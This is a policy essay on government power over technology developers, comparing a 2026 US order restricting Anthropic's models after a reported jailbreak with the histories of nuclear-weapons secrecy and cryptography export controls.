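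Critics of the order have better evidence on how the government acted than on why. Officials gave Anthropic no written account of the flaw and published no standard for how serious a jailbreak must be to justify a recall. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough, every developer would have to stop releasing models, because every developer's safeguards have such weaknesses. Other models that could perform the same tasks stayed on sale.

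Some officials spoke as though the controls were punishment for how Anthropic had treated them. One told Axios, "They screwed us," and officials told Fox Business that Anthropic could have avoided the controls by engaging more deeply. After the Pentagon dispute, it is hard to rule out a grudge. But no judge has found retaliation in this case, as Judge Lin did in the Pentagon case, and the government lifted the controls after 18 days. If it had mainly wanted to hurt Anthropic, it could have kept the company's best models off the market for much longer.

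The order is also hard to explain as a move in the AI race. A government that cared only about staying ahead of China would not have taken a leading American model away from American users. Fear of foreign intelligence services is a form of rivalry, but officials would worry about a tool for breaking into computers even if no other country were developing AI, because criminals could use it too. The order's cause therefore looks fairly independent of the race, and its immediate effect was to slow a developer down.

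The order's later effects are more troubling. The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls* reports that Lutnick reserved the right to restore the licence requirement if Anthropic did not keep its commitments. Anthropic's published commitments include earlier government access to new models, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks and computing power for government tests. All of these plausibly relate to safety, and the company says some continue older work. But an official who can take a product off the market by letter can also ask for things unrelated to safety, such as removing a contractual limit on surveillance.

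On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". The administration approved a broad launch in July. In August, according to the Center for American Progress, the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework but did not publish it. The Center warns that under secret rules, an administration could name one political party's committee a trusted partner before an election and exclude the other party's. This hypothetical case shows how a power to restrict dangerous models could help people stay in office. Although the Center criticizes the administration, it accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another government might have done the same.

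### Telling a protective order from a harmful one

Anthropic objected to how the government used its power, but did not deny that it should have such a power. In its statement on the day of the order, it wrote that the government "should have the ability to block unsafe deployments" through a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts. The Indian Express' *You might not be able to use Anthropic’s Fable 5. Here’s why* notes that the company had called for something similar only days earlier. Anthropic's complaints were specific enough for an outsider to check, and several of them hold up, which matters because a company can easily support a power in principle and then oppose every use of it.

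Compulsion is therefore not inherently dangerous. A developer can be wrong about its own product, and a government that could never overrule it would have to rely on the developer to notice the mistake. But not every order that restricts a model is protective, because officials can use a restriction to punish a critic, favour a competitor or extract a concession. Four features, taken together, are a better way to distinguish dangerous orders from protective ones.

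| Feature | In a protective order | In the order of 12 June |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Officials want to prevent harm to the public, and the order reaches no further than that harm requires | Officials wanted a stronger safeguard, but the order also shut out allies and Anthropic's own staff |
| Evidence | Officials show the developer what they found, in confidence if necessary | Officials described the flaw by phone |
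| Process | A published rule applies to every comparable model, and developers have time to answer | The order hit one company within hours, on an untried legal theory |
| Review | Somebody independent can overturn the order, and it expires unless officials justify it again | The order ran "until further notice", and the official who issued it decided when to end it |

Purpose is the hardest of these to observe, because officials can always claim to be protecting the public. How closely the order fits the supposed harm is better evidence than their statements. The ban on every foreigner fit the reported flaw much less closely than an order to repair one classifier would have.

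Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google are drafting a common scale for rating jailbreaks. It would measure how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily somebody could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to discover. Amazon's finding would score low on the first two measures by Anthropic's account and high on both by the officials' account. With a shared scale, the two sides would at least have known which facts to check first. But developers should not be the only ones writing a standard for when the government may recall their products.

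Speed was the best argument for acting on 12 June, and a statute could preserve it while requiring process and review. Officials could suspend a model immediately for a few days, but they would have to hand over their evidence in that time and persuade a judge before extending the suspension. The case for acting on thin evidence is strongest in the first hours and weakens quickly, since engineers can rerun a reported jailbreak on several models and compare the results. The Center for American Progress proposes a similar temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a vote in Congress to overturn the restriction.

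Equal treatment matters for safety as well as fairness. If a company's competitors have models with the same weakness, an order against that company alone can help a less careful developer win, as a one-sided safety floor can in the race model.

An order with a harmful purpose is still harmful when it follows good procedure. An act of Congress, for example, would not make an unreliable model fit for autonomous weapons. A protective order issued through bad procedure can still work at the time, but it leaves the next official with a power that has no stated limits. The June order may have been well meant, and it ended quickly, but both depended on Lutnick and the people around him, because no rule required them to give reasons or to stop.

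## What the history of nuclear weapons shows

The disputes of 2026 are too recent to show whether officials would keep pressing AI developers after a rivalry ended. Nuclear weapons have a much longer history, in which the United States twice outlasted the rival it was arming against, first Germany in 1945 and then the Soviet Union in 1991. Between those years, officials overruled their own technical advisers and hid a radioactive release from the people living downwind. They also made the weapons safer, sometimes against the wishes of the armed forces.

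The government owned the bomb project, and the scientists were its employees, contractors or advisers, so most of this history does not involve a state compelling a company. It is better evidence of what a state does with a dangerous technology, and with experts who object, than of how it treats an independent developer.

### The bomb project after Germany fell out of the race

Fear of a German bomb was the original reason for the Manhattan Project, the American-led wartime programme to build an atomic weapon. In June 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton warned that Germany might drop atomic bombs the following year, although he had seen no intelligence on the subject. Around the same time, German officials were deciding that a bomb would take more effort than they could spare.

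The Allies found this out gradually. By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied that he could not treat this as final while any doubt remained. Secretary of War Henry Stimson told a few members of Congress in February 1944 that the country was probably in a race with Germany, but by June he was describing the race in the past tense. In November Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific leader of a mission that searched captured German laboratories, concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one soon.

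The project did not slow down. Groves later testified that Stimson had told him to save even a single day if he could, to end the war sooner.

The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat did leave the Manhattan Project. He explains in *Rotblat Account*, an excerpt from a 1985 memoir, that he had joined to deter Hitler from using a bomb and saw no purpose in staying once Germany had given up trying to build one. Security officers had compiled a dossier accusing him of planning to take the bomb's secrets to the Soviets. Their chief conceded that the dossier was worthless but still forbade Rotblat to tell his colleagues why he was leaving.

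Rotblat's account may be too simple. In *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, Wellerstein (2012) relays a biographer's argument that the British pushed Rotblat out during a diplomatic quarrel because he had kept his Polish citizenship. In a comment on the post, Stan Norris, a biographer of Groves, adds that Groves tried to limit the spread of the news about Germany to keep the scientists working.

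If Norris is right, Groves had some success. Franck, Hughes and colleagues, who worked at the project's Chicago laboratory, wrote in *The Franck Report* (June 1945) that they had lived in "constant apprehension" of German achievements "to the last day of the European war". But Goudsmit had reached his conclusion about six months before Germany surrendered. Officials who control the intelligence about a rival can keep their staff racing after the officials themselves have begun to doubt that there is a race.

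The Franck Report urged the United States to demonstrate the bomb on a desert or a barren island before representatives of other nations. Franck and colleagues feared that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for an agreement on nuclear weapons. They expected an arms race to begin in earnest by the morning after the first demonstration, and thought other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, four years after the report. The report also argued that even if a race was inevitable, there was reason to delay revealing the bomb, because other countries would start in earnest later if they remained unsure that it worked.

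Officials had largely settled the matter by then. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), a short history of the document, recounts that the Interim Committee, which advised Stimson, had decided on 1 June in favour of using the bomb on Japan without warning. The scientists also disagreed among themselves. On 16 June a panel that included J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, reported that it could think of no demonstration likely to end the war.

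In July the physicist Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues tried to reach President Truman directly. *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945) accepted that atomic attacks might be effective and that the country might be forced to use them, but asked Truman to rule them out unless Japan had first seen detailed peace terms and refused to surrender. Neither Truman nor Stimson saw the petition before the bombing of Hiroshima, according to the museum's introduction to it.

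Officials later made lists that sorted the petition's signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and often recorded when they had left the project. Gene Dannen, who published the petition with details from these lists, infers that officials used them to retaliate. That is plausible, but the lists alone do not prove that anyone lost a job for signing.

### Whether Japan and the Soviet Union explain the decision

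The United States was still at war with Japan and had good reason to finish a weapon that might end the war. This explains most of what happened between late 1944 and August 1945, and it is consistent with the instructions Groves received.

But the United States was not racing Japan to build the bomb. CERN Courier notes that people at Los Alamos commonly knew that Japan lacked the resources to make atomic weapons, yet few of them questioned whether to continue. The project's purpose had changed from deterring a country that might have a bomb to attacking a country that could not build one. Vannevar Bush, who oversaw wartime research, had told President Roosevelt in 1943 that this would be a real shift in emphasis. The last stage of the project therefore passes the test of cause, in the narrow sense that no competitor was about to build a bomb first.

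The other explanation, that the United States expected a race with the Soviet Union, fits the period after Japan's surrender much better than the war years. Rotblat recalled Groves saying at a dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat published this four decades later, and Wellerstein finds it believable but almost too neat. Even if Groves said it, one general's remark does not establish why Roosevelt and Truman kept funding the project. After Japan surrendered, the United States had the world's only atomic bombs, but it still enlarged its stockpile from two weapons at the end of 1945 to about 170 at the end of 1949.

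In the formal race model, a lone developer takes no risks because it has nobody to beat. The American monopoly was the closest case in nuclear history, but officials kept building weapons because they expected the monopoly to end.

Some of the pressure to continue did not depend on having an enemy. When Rotblat asked scientists why they had stayed, they most often said they were curious whether the calculations were right. Others feared for their careers. Franck and colleagues also had to answer the argument that Congress and the public would expect a return on the money already spent.

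The German case therefore only partly supports the view that state pressure outlasts a race. The work went on after the first rivalry ended, but a war and a likely new rival gave officials other reasons to continue. The case is still evidence against the hope that an agreement with one competitor would by itself stop a government's AI project, because officials may have found another use for the technology by the time the original one disappears.

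### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

In September 1949 Truman announced that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission, which by then ran the American nuclear programme, asked its scientific advisers whether to begin an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, known as the "Super".

An atomic bomb gets its energy by splitting heavy atoms. A hydrogen bomb uses that kind of explosion to ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, whose atoms then fuse. Deuterium is cheap, and adding more of it makes a bigger explosion, so the only limit on the bomb's power is how large a weapon an aircraft or ship can carry.

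The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by Oppenheimer, told the Commission on 30 October that none of the eight members present supported an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. They put the chance of building one within five years at better than even. They objected mainly because the bomb would be useful chiefly for destroying very large areas, so a decision to use it would be a decision to kill a vast number of civilians.

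They disagreed about what to promise. Six members thought the United States should never produce the weapon. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought this could work even without inspectors, because existing instruments would probably detect a rival's test. If a country cheated, the United States could still retaliate with its atomic bombs.

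The six in the majority also responded to the argument that the race with the Soviets required an American Super. They wrote that if the Soviets did build a Super, an American one would not deter them, and the large American stock of atomic bombs would be about as effective in retaliation. The six did not oppose nuclear weapons in general, since the committee's same report asked for studies of how to produce more bomb material and for more work on battlefield atomic weapons.

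The Commission split three to two against the project. David Lilienthal, the chairman, passed the commissioners' views to Truman in *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (1949). He thought the weapon would add nothing to American strength and would set back the country's efforts for peace. Henry Smyth, who also opposed the project, pointed out that Truman could reverse a decision to wait more easily than a decision to go ahead at full speed. Gordon Dean, on the other side, feared that renouncing the bomb would give the Soviets a monopoly. He wanted to approach Moscow secretly about controls first, and to build the weapon if that failed.

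Truman then asked Lilienthal and the secretaries of state and defence to advise him. Coffey recounts in *Building the hydrogen bomb* that Truman had already made up his mind when they came to see him on 31 January 1950. "What the hell are we waiting for?" he asked, and the meeting was over in seven minutes. That day he announced that the Commission would "continue its work" on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. In March, according to The New York Review of Books, he secretly ordered an all-out effort.

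Truman had the legal authority to overrule his advisers, and voters could remove him, so people who want elected governments to decide such questions can defend his decision. They have a weaker case for how he made and announced it. Officials had debated the question almost entirely in secret. Lilienthal and two colleagues had asked Truman to explain the decision to the country along with the basic facts about the weapon, but he gave the public only a short statement.

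### How far the Soviet test explains the decision

The timing is strong evidence that the race drove the decision. The physicist Edward Teller had wanted to build a hydrogen bomb since before the Manhattan Project, and in April 1946 he claimed that one could probably be ready within two years. Truman did not order an all-out programme for more than three years after that, but he did so within about six months of announcing the Soviet test. The commissioners wrote that they had been reviewing their whole programme since learning of the test, and they thought the Soviets could probably build a hydrogen bomb about as fast as the Americans.

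Other pressures reinforced the fear. According to History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb*, Truman complained that the military establishment was blitzing him into it. Days before the final meeting, he also learned that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the wartime project, had confessed to spying for the Soviets. Coffey thinks that after so much bad news Truman simply needed to look tough. But most of that news was about communist successes, so even this domestic motive depended on the rivalry.

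Historians disagree about whether the advisers' policy would have worked. Herbert York, who had directed a weapons laboratory, reviews the declassified report in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* and judges the committee's opposition to have been basically correct. Coffey thinks the advice would have made no real difference in the end, because the Soviets were already working on a hydrogen bomb and their success would have set off an American crash programme. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, later wrote that Soviet leaders would have taken American restraint for a trick or weakness.

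York can be right that the United States could safely have waited, even if Coffey and Sakharov are right that waiting would not have stopped the Soviets. Nobody can know whether the pledge that Fermi and Rabi proposed would have held, because Truman never offered it.

The hydrogen bomb decision therefore fails the test of cause fairly clearly, because without a rival Truman would probably not have ordered the programme when he did. The Truman Library's *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950) also bears on the test of remedy. In it, Truman promised to continue the work "until a satisfactory plan for international control of atomic energy is achieved". This meant, in effect, that the pressure would end with the race, but no such plan followed, so nobody could hold him to it.

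### The removal of Oppenheimer's clearance

In December 1953 the Atomic Energy Commission suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance, which he needed to advise on nuclear weapons. Polenberg (2002), in *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, prints the letter of charges. Most concerned his past associations with communists, but they also included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb.

A three-member board held a secret hearing in the spring of 1954 and voted two to one against Oppenheimer. The foreword to *The Ruin of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (McMillan, 2018) states plainly that illegal conduct by the government corrupted the hearing. The FBI, for example, had listened in on Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyer. The dissenting member of the board called the judgment "a black mark on the escutcheon of our country". In June the Commission upheld the judgment four to one, a day before his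 clearance would have expired anyway. The secretary of energy vacated the decision in 2022.

It is uncertain how far officials were punishing Oppenheimer for his advice. The board's majority found his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbing. The Commission's majority said it based its decision on defects in his character and on his associations, not on his opinions. But the Commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, was one of the two commissioners who had supported the hydrogen bomb in 1949, and he had other quarrels with Oppenheimer.

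The hearing could hardly have helped the United States win the race for the hydrogen bomb, because the Commission had already tested one on 1 November 1952. That bomb was about five hundred times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Rivalry with the Soviet Union was part of the background, since fear of Soviet spies was real after the Fuchs case. But much of the hearing looks like officials punishing a critic, as Judge Lin found in the Anthropic case. A government can do that whether or not it is in a race.

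Groves's conduct suggests that officials tolerate awkward experts as long as they need them. During the war he cleared people whom his security officers distrusted, because their knowledge was vital. Wellerstein reproduces a November 1946 letter in which Groves told Lilienthal that he saw no reason why the Commission could not now get rid of such people. Groves had also cleared Oppenheimer, but at the 1954 hearing he testified that under his reading of the law he would not do so again, however useful Oppenheimer was.

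### Secrets that nobody had to classify

An official normally has to decide that government information is secret. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 reversed this for nuclear information. It defined "restricted data" as all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power. Such data were secret from the moment anyone thought of them, unless the Atomic Energy Commission decided that publishing them would do no harm. Lawyers often call this information "born secret". The rule applied to private citizens as well as government employees, and the Act allowed the death penalty for disclosing the data with intent to injure the United States.

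Congress passed this law three years before any other country had a bomb, to keep the American monopoly in anticipation of a rival. Lilienthal's Commission tried several times in its first years to loosen the system. According to Wellerstein, these attempts failed for various reasons, the worst of which were the shocks of 1949 and early 1950. These were the Soviet test, the hydrogen bomb debate and the exposure of Fuchs. Rivalry thus helps explain why the rules stayed strict.

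The best-known test of the rules came in 1979, when the government sued to stop *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, from printing an article by Howard Morland. Morland, a freelance writer, had worked out the basic design of a hydrogen bomb from public documents, interviews and tours of weapons plants. The government's lawyers argued that the article contained restricted data even if Morland had used only public sources.

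On 26 March a federal judge, Robert Warren, forbade publication. He accepted that this was an exceptional restriction on the press, but thought that wrongly allowing publication might contribute to nuclear war. The magazine appealed. In September, before the appeals court ruled, a Wisconsin newspaper published a letter by another amateur researcher containing much of the same information. The government dropped the case and *The Progressive* printed the article. No appeals court ever decided whether the government may treat a private person's own deductions as secret.

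The government held the article back for about six months, then lost control of the information when a second outsider worked out similar facts. Secrecy had worked far better at Hanford, where the public did not know there was anything to ask about.

### The radioactive release at Hanford

Hanford, in Washington State, produced plutonium for American bombs. In December 1949 its operators deliberately released radioactive gas over the surrounding area in an experiment called the Green Run. GAO's *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1993), a fact sheet by the investigative arm of Congress, explains that the purpose was to learn how to detect distant nuclear activity by monitoring the air. The Soviets had tested an atomic bomb about three months earlier, and American officials badly wanted to know how much plutonium they were making.

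Plutonium plants dissolve used reactor fuel, which releases iodine-131, a radioactive substance that collects in the thyroid gland. Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity about every eight days, so operators normally let the fuel cool for 90 to 100 days before dissolving it. According to the presidential committee on human radiation experiments, ACHRE, the fuel in the Green Run had cooled for only 16 days, and the operators did not run the scrubbers that normally removed an estimated 90% of the iodine.

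About a quarter of the original iodine-131 remains after 16 days, and about 0.04% after 90 days, so the fuel contained some 600 times as much iodine-131 as usual. Without the scrubbers, about ten times as much of it could escape. By this rough calculation, the same quantity of fuel could release roughly 6,000 times as much iodine-131 as in normal operation.

ACHRE estimated that the Green Run released roughly 8,000 curies of iodine-131, and a later reanalysis put the figure at about 11,000, plus or minus 3,000. (A curie is 37 billion radioactive decays per second.) The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station released about 15 curies of iodine-131. Published figures for the Green Run differ so much because some, such as GAO's figure of almost 28,000 curies, cover all the radioactive materials released.

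The harm to health is harder to establish. The National Park Service blames the Green Run for long-term illness in many people who lived downwind. It also reports that Hanford released 739,000 curies of iodine-131 between 1944 and 1972. By that figure, the Green Run accounted for only about 1% of the total, and doctors could seldom attribute one person's cancer to it. GAO found that the test "was not unsafe at the time", though the release exceeded local limits already in place.

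Rivalry with the Soviet Union caused the experiment, but it does not explain why the public did not learn of it until the 1980s. Any military value in hiding the test had surely faded long before. The Commission sometimes used secrecy to protect itself. In 1947 one of its officers ordered staff to withhold documents on human experiments if these might damage public opinion or lead to lawsuits, though that order concerned medical experiments and not Hanford. Because the test was secret, families near Hanford did not know they had reason to avoid local milk, a main route by which iodine-131 reaches children.

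### What remained after the Soviet Union collapsed

The end of the Cold War is a better test than the defeat of Germany of whether ending an arms race works as a remedy. The United States was not fighting a world war at the time, and no equal rival replaced the Soviet Union for many years.

Much of the activity that the race had driven did stop. The American stockpile fell from about 21,400 warheads in 1990 to about 11,000 in 1994. The United States carried out its last nuclear test explosion in September 1992 and shut down much of its weapons production. The government also became less secretive. At the end of 1993 the Department of Energy began to publish records of old tests and experiments, and the following month President Clinton set up the committee that investigated the Green Run.

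The legal powers remain in force. Restricted data are classified from the moment they are created, the government controls every part of weapons production, and a president can order the use of nuclear weapons without anyone else's consent. Nobody had to vote to keep these powers, because none of them had an expiry date.

The survival of these powers does not prove abuse, since a bomb design is as dangerous in the hands of terrorists as it was in the hands of Soviet engineers, and Russia and China still have nuclear weapons. But when the rivalry eased, officials cut what was expensive, such as warheads and tests. They had less reason to give up authority, which costs almost nothing to keep. An agreement to slow AI development might likewise reduce spending and haste fairly quickly, while leaving in place whatever powers over developers the government had acquired.

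### Civilian custody and locks on warheads

State control also made nuclear weapons safer in ways that the armed forces would probably not have chosen. Under the 1946 Act, the civilian Commission kept physical custody of the bombs. Military leaders objected that divided custody would slow them down in an emergency and leave their crews unfamiliar with the weapons. In 1948 they asked Truman to give them custody, and he refused. His defence secretary, James Forrestal, wrote in his diary that Truman did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop one.

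The arrangement did not last. Truman transferred a few complete weapons to the military in 1951, during the Korean War, and the armed forces gained custody of most of the stockpile under President Eisenhower. Military urgency weakened this safeguard, much as the second position would predict.

Locks then provided some of the control that custody once had. In 1960 members of Congress toured bases in Europe where American bombs were loaded on allied aircraft, sometimes guarded by a single American sentry. Engineers at the government's weapons laboratories designed coded locks, called permissive action links, which prevent anyone without the code from arming a weapon. President Kennedy ordered them for American nuclear weapons in Europe in June 1962.

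Many officers resisted the locks because a lock might fail or a code might not arrive in time. Among the land-based forces, the Strategic Air Command, which operated the long-range bombers and missiles, resisted longest. The Navy's missile submarines went without such locks for decades. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, claimed that the Air Force had set the launch codes of its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that the lock could not delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this.

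Accidents were a separate problem. In January 1961 a bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A safety engineer at the Sandia weapons laboratory later concluded that a single simple switch had prevented one of them from exploding. In the 1970s Sandia designed much safer arming systems, but the armed forces took many years to fit them to older weapons.

This record shows that government control can add safeguards as well as remove them. During the nuclear arms race, presidents and civilian engineers imposed precautions on reluctant officers, which no private company had the authority to do.

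The precautions all suited the president, however, because they prevented accidents and stopped people from using a weapon without orders. None of them limited what a president could order. If governments treat AI the same way, they will want models that resist theft and obey only authorised users. They will be much less interested in models that refuse an authorised user's illegal orders, even though such refusals are the most important safeguard against a seizure of power.

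### Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

The history of nuclear weapons is most useful as evidence of how officials behave. They found new purposes for a project after the original one was gone, lost patience with experts they no longer needed, and used secrecy for their own convenience as well as for security. None of this behavior depended on the technology being nuclear, and officials who deal with AI have similar incentives.

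AI developers are in a very different position from the nuclear scientists. Under the 1946 Act the government owned all fissionable material, and companies that ran its plants, such as General Electric at Hanford, worked under contract. Szilard and Oppenheimer had no product to withhold and no revenue of their own. They could write a report or resign, while Anthropic could refuse in public, sue in two courts and keep selling to other customers. The agency that accused Oppenheimer also appointed the board that heard his case, whereas Lin worked for neither side. Proposals for a national AI project, which often take the Manhattan Project as their model, would move AI researchers closer to Oppenheimer's position.

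AI also has an enormous civilian market. The advisers of 1949 could say that the hydrogen bomb had no known peaceful use, so keeping it secret took nothing away from civilians. If officials classified all AI research from the moment it was produced, they would cut off businesses, hospitals and universities, all of which would object. That makes the most extreme nuclear controls less likely for AI. But the civilian market also gives officials another way to put pressure on a company, because it can lose customers, as Anthropic briefly did in June.

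The origins of nuclear weapons and AI differ less than people often suppose. Chemists at a research institute in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in 1938, outside any weapons programme, and Franck and colleagues accept that scientists initiated the development of the American bomb. The state's monopoly began at the next stage, which required enormous factories. With AI, private companies have also built the equivalent of those factories, so a government that wants control has to take it from an owner, whereas Roosevelt could pay for the plants and keep them.

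The comparison with nuclear weapons fails most seriously because AI models can be copied. A warhead is in one place at a time, and making another takes rare material and a large industrial plant. Guards, civilian custodians and locks all rely on this. Someone who steals a model's weights can make any number of copies and retrain them, so the most successful nuclear safety measures are among the hardest to transfer to AI. The nearest equivalent to uranium is the advanced chips that models run on, and most of those are in commercial data centres rather than at fenced government sites.

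## What the history of cryptography controls shows

Encryption software is as easy to copy as an AI model, and private companies and academics have created much of it. Its history therefore includes many cases in which officials pressed independent developers to change a product, which is rare in the history of the nuclear programme. These cases also help distinguish the effects of state pressure from those of competition, because officials often wanted weaker encryption, while a company racing its competitors would usually try to sell stronger encryption than theirs.

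Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. A key's length is measured in binary digits, or bits, and each additional bit doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try.

### A short key and strong tables

In 1973 the US National Bureau of Standards asked developers to propose an encryption method for the government's unclassified data. It eventually chose one from IBM, after consulting the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. The method became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which had a 56-bit key. Critics alleged that the NSA had forced IBM to shorten the key and had hidden a "trapdoor" in the design.

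The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978) rejected the trapdoor charge. It found that the NSA "convinced IBM that a reduced key size was sufficient" and indirectly helped to develop the S-boxes, the tables that the cipher uses to scramble data. It also found that IBM made the decisions and agreed that the key was long enough for commercial use. By this account, the NSA persuaded IBM rather than compelling it, but the account is based partly on interviews with the NSA and IBM.

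According to an NSA history declassified much later, the agency had wanted 48-bit keys and IBM had wanted 64-bit keys, so they compromised on 56. At a workshop in 1976, Bureau officials estimated that their existing machines would need 17,000 years to try every 56-bit key. The same machines could have tried every 48-bit key in about 66 years, because there are only 1/256 as many. One scientist argued that by 1990 a $72 million machine could try every 56-bit key within a day. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, found a DES key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000.

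The S-boxes looked just as suspicious at first. IBM would not publish all the criteria behind them, saying the NSA had asked it to keep some of what it had learned secret. Around 1990 two Israeli researchers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, published an attack that tracks how small differences between messages pass through a cipher. DES resisted it surprisingly well. One of IBM's designers then confirmed that the company had known about the attack in 1974 and had designed the S-boxes to withstand it. For more than a decade, outsiders had been unable to tell whether the secrecy hid a strength or sabotage.

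The NSA therefore favoured a key that a rich attacker might one day find by trying every possibility, but it also helped to protect the cipher against an easier attack. In Route Fifty's *NSA reveals its secret* (2011), an NSA evaluator named George denies that the agency wanted a weak cipher, since American banks and the government would use it. He says his colleagues did not provide for a longer key because they did not expect DES to last as long as it did. Most scientists told the Senate committee that DES would be adequate for at least five to ten years, which fits his account. The short key became dangerous partly because people kept using it after that.

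### Secrecy orders and voluntary review

In the late 1970s officials also tried to limit what private researchers could publish. An NSA employee wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional society, that some of its members' work might break export law. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) recounts that Stanford researchers, including Martin Hellman, consulted their university's lawyers and still gave their talk on public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. A Senate committee concluded that the employee had written on his own initiative, but it also criticised the export regulations, which were vague enough to discourage research by themselves.

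The secrecy orders that the Patent Office issued in 1978 were clearly state compulsion. It ordered George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin, to keep secret an encryption device he had applied to patent. It gave the same order to three engineers in Seattle who had applied to patent an inexpensive voice scrambler. According to the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), the penalty for disobeying was a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The Patent Office did not tell Davida why it had issued the order, how long it would last or whether he could appeal.

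NSA staff disagreed about whether to keep the scrambler secret. According to an agency history quoted in Schneier on Security's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021), the research staff and the staff who protected American communications both opposed secrecy. One official thought it was "too late to try to close the door" on a technique that was already public. The Operations directorate, whose job was interception, argued for secrecy.

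Both orders ended within the year, after protests and press coverage. A senator had asked for a hearing at which the scrambler's inventors could answer the NSA, but Reason's *Data Privacy* reports that the agency never asked for their views. It announced that the danger was "less severe than originally perceived". Officials decided for themselves when to end the orders, as they did with the June 2026 order against Anthropic.

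The NSA then tried a milder approach. In 1981 a group of academics and officials recommended voluntary prepublication review, in which researchers could send the NSA their papers and it could suggest changes. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. The scheme was closer to a request than an order because it added no penalty for ignoring the NSA's advice, though export law still applied.

### The Clipper chip

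In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but let the police decrypt them. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and investigators with legal authority could obtain both halves. During each call the chip would send a block of data to help investigators identify the key they needed. Companies did not have to use Clipper, but the government planned to buy phones that contained it and to make them easier to export than other strong encryption.

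In 1994 Matthew Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, showed that a user could counterfeit this block of data. The check meant to detect fakes had only 65,536 possible values, so a user could find a fake that passed by trial and error. A criminal could therefore have used the chip's strong encryption while locking the police out.

Blaze's discovery showed that officials can fail to get the access they have designed for themselves, even when the NSA does the engineering, though it did not let anyone listen to other people's calls. The chip's cipher was secret, but Blaze found the flaw by experimenting with a prototype. Sales were poor, since foreign customers had little reason to buy a phone whose keys American officials held. The administration gave up on the chip within a few years.

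### Export limits, PGP and Bernstein

American law also treated strong encryption as a munition, so companies needed a licence to sell it abroad. In the 1990s officials readily approved mass-market software only if its keys were short, typically 40 bits. A machine that could try every 56-bit key in a day could try every 40-bit key in less than two seconds. Companies had to sell a weak version abroad, sell a weak version to everyone or give up the foreign market.

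In 1991, the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program that gave ordinary people strong encryption for email. Copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal investigators spent about three years examining whether Zimmermann had broken the export law, then closed the case in January 1996 without charging him. By then MIT Press had published PGP's source code as a printed book. The rules did not restrict books, and a reader in another country could scan the pages and rebuild the program.

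Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, but the State Department told him he would need a licence. He sued in 1995. A federal judge ruled that source code is a form of speech and that the licensing system violated the First Amendment. In 1999 an appeals court panel agreed by two to one, but the full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules in January 2000, before the rehearing took place, and the case ended without a final ruling on whether the old controls had been constitutional.

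The courts helped defeat the controls without settling the law. Commercial pressure probably mattered at least as much. Shops and banks could not do business online without strong encryption, and American software companies complained that they were losing sales to foreign competitors that could offer it.

### The weakness that stayed behind

At the start of a secure connection, a browser and a web server agree on an encryption method. In the 1990s servers had to accept weak "export-grade" methods to communicate with exported browsers. Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015) explains that officials considered these methods strong enough for everyday use but weak enough for the US government to break. After the rules changed, the weak options remained in the software, and many server operators never switched them off.

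In March 2015, researchers announced FREAK, a flaw that let an attacker push some connections back to export-grade encryption. FREAK also depended on browser bugs, so the export rules were not its only cause. Logjam followed in May. It resulted from a flaw in the protocol itself and affected all modern browsers. Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned the internet for servers exposed to FREAK, and Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2015) did the same for Logjam.

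| Servers | FREAK, 3 March 2015 | FREAK, later scan | Logjam, at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Million most popular domains | 9.6% | 8.5% | 8.4% |
| Sites with certificates that browsers trust | 36.7% | 6.5% | 3.4% |
| All secure web servers | 26.3% | 11.8% | not reported |
| Mail servers (SMTP) | not reported | not reported | 14.8% |

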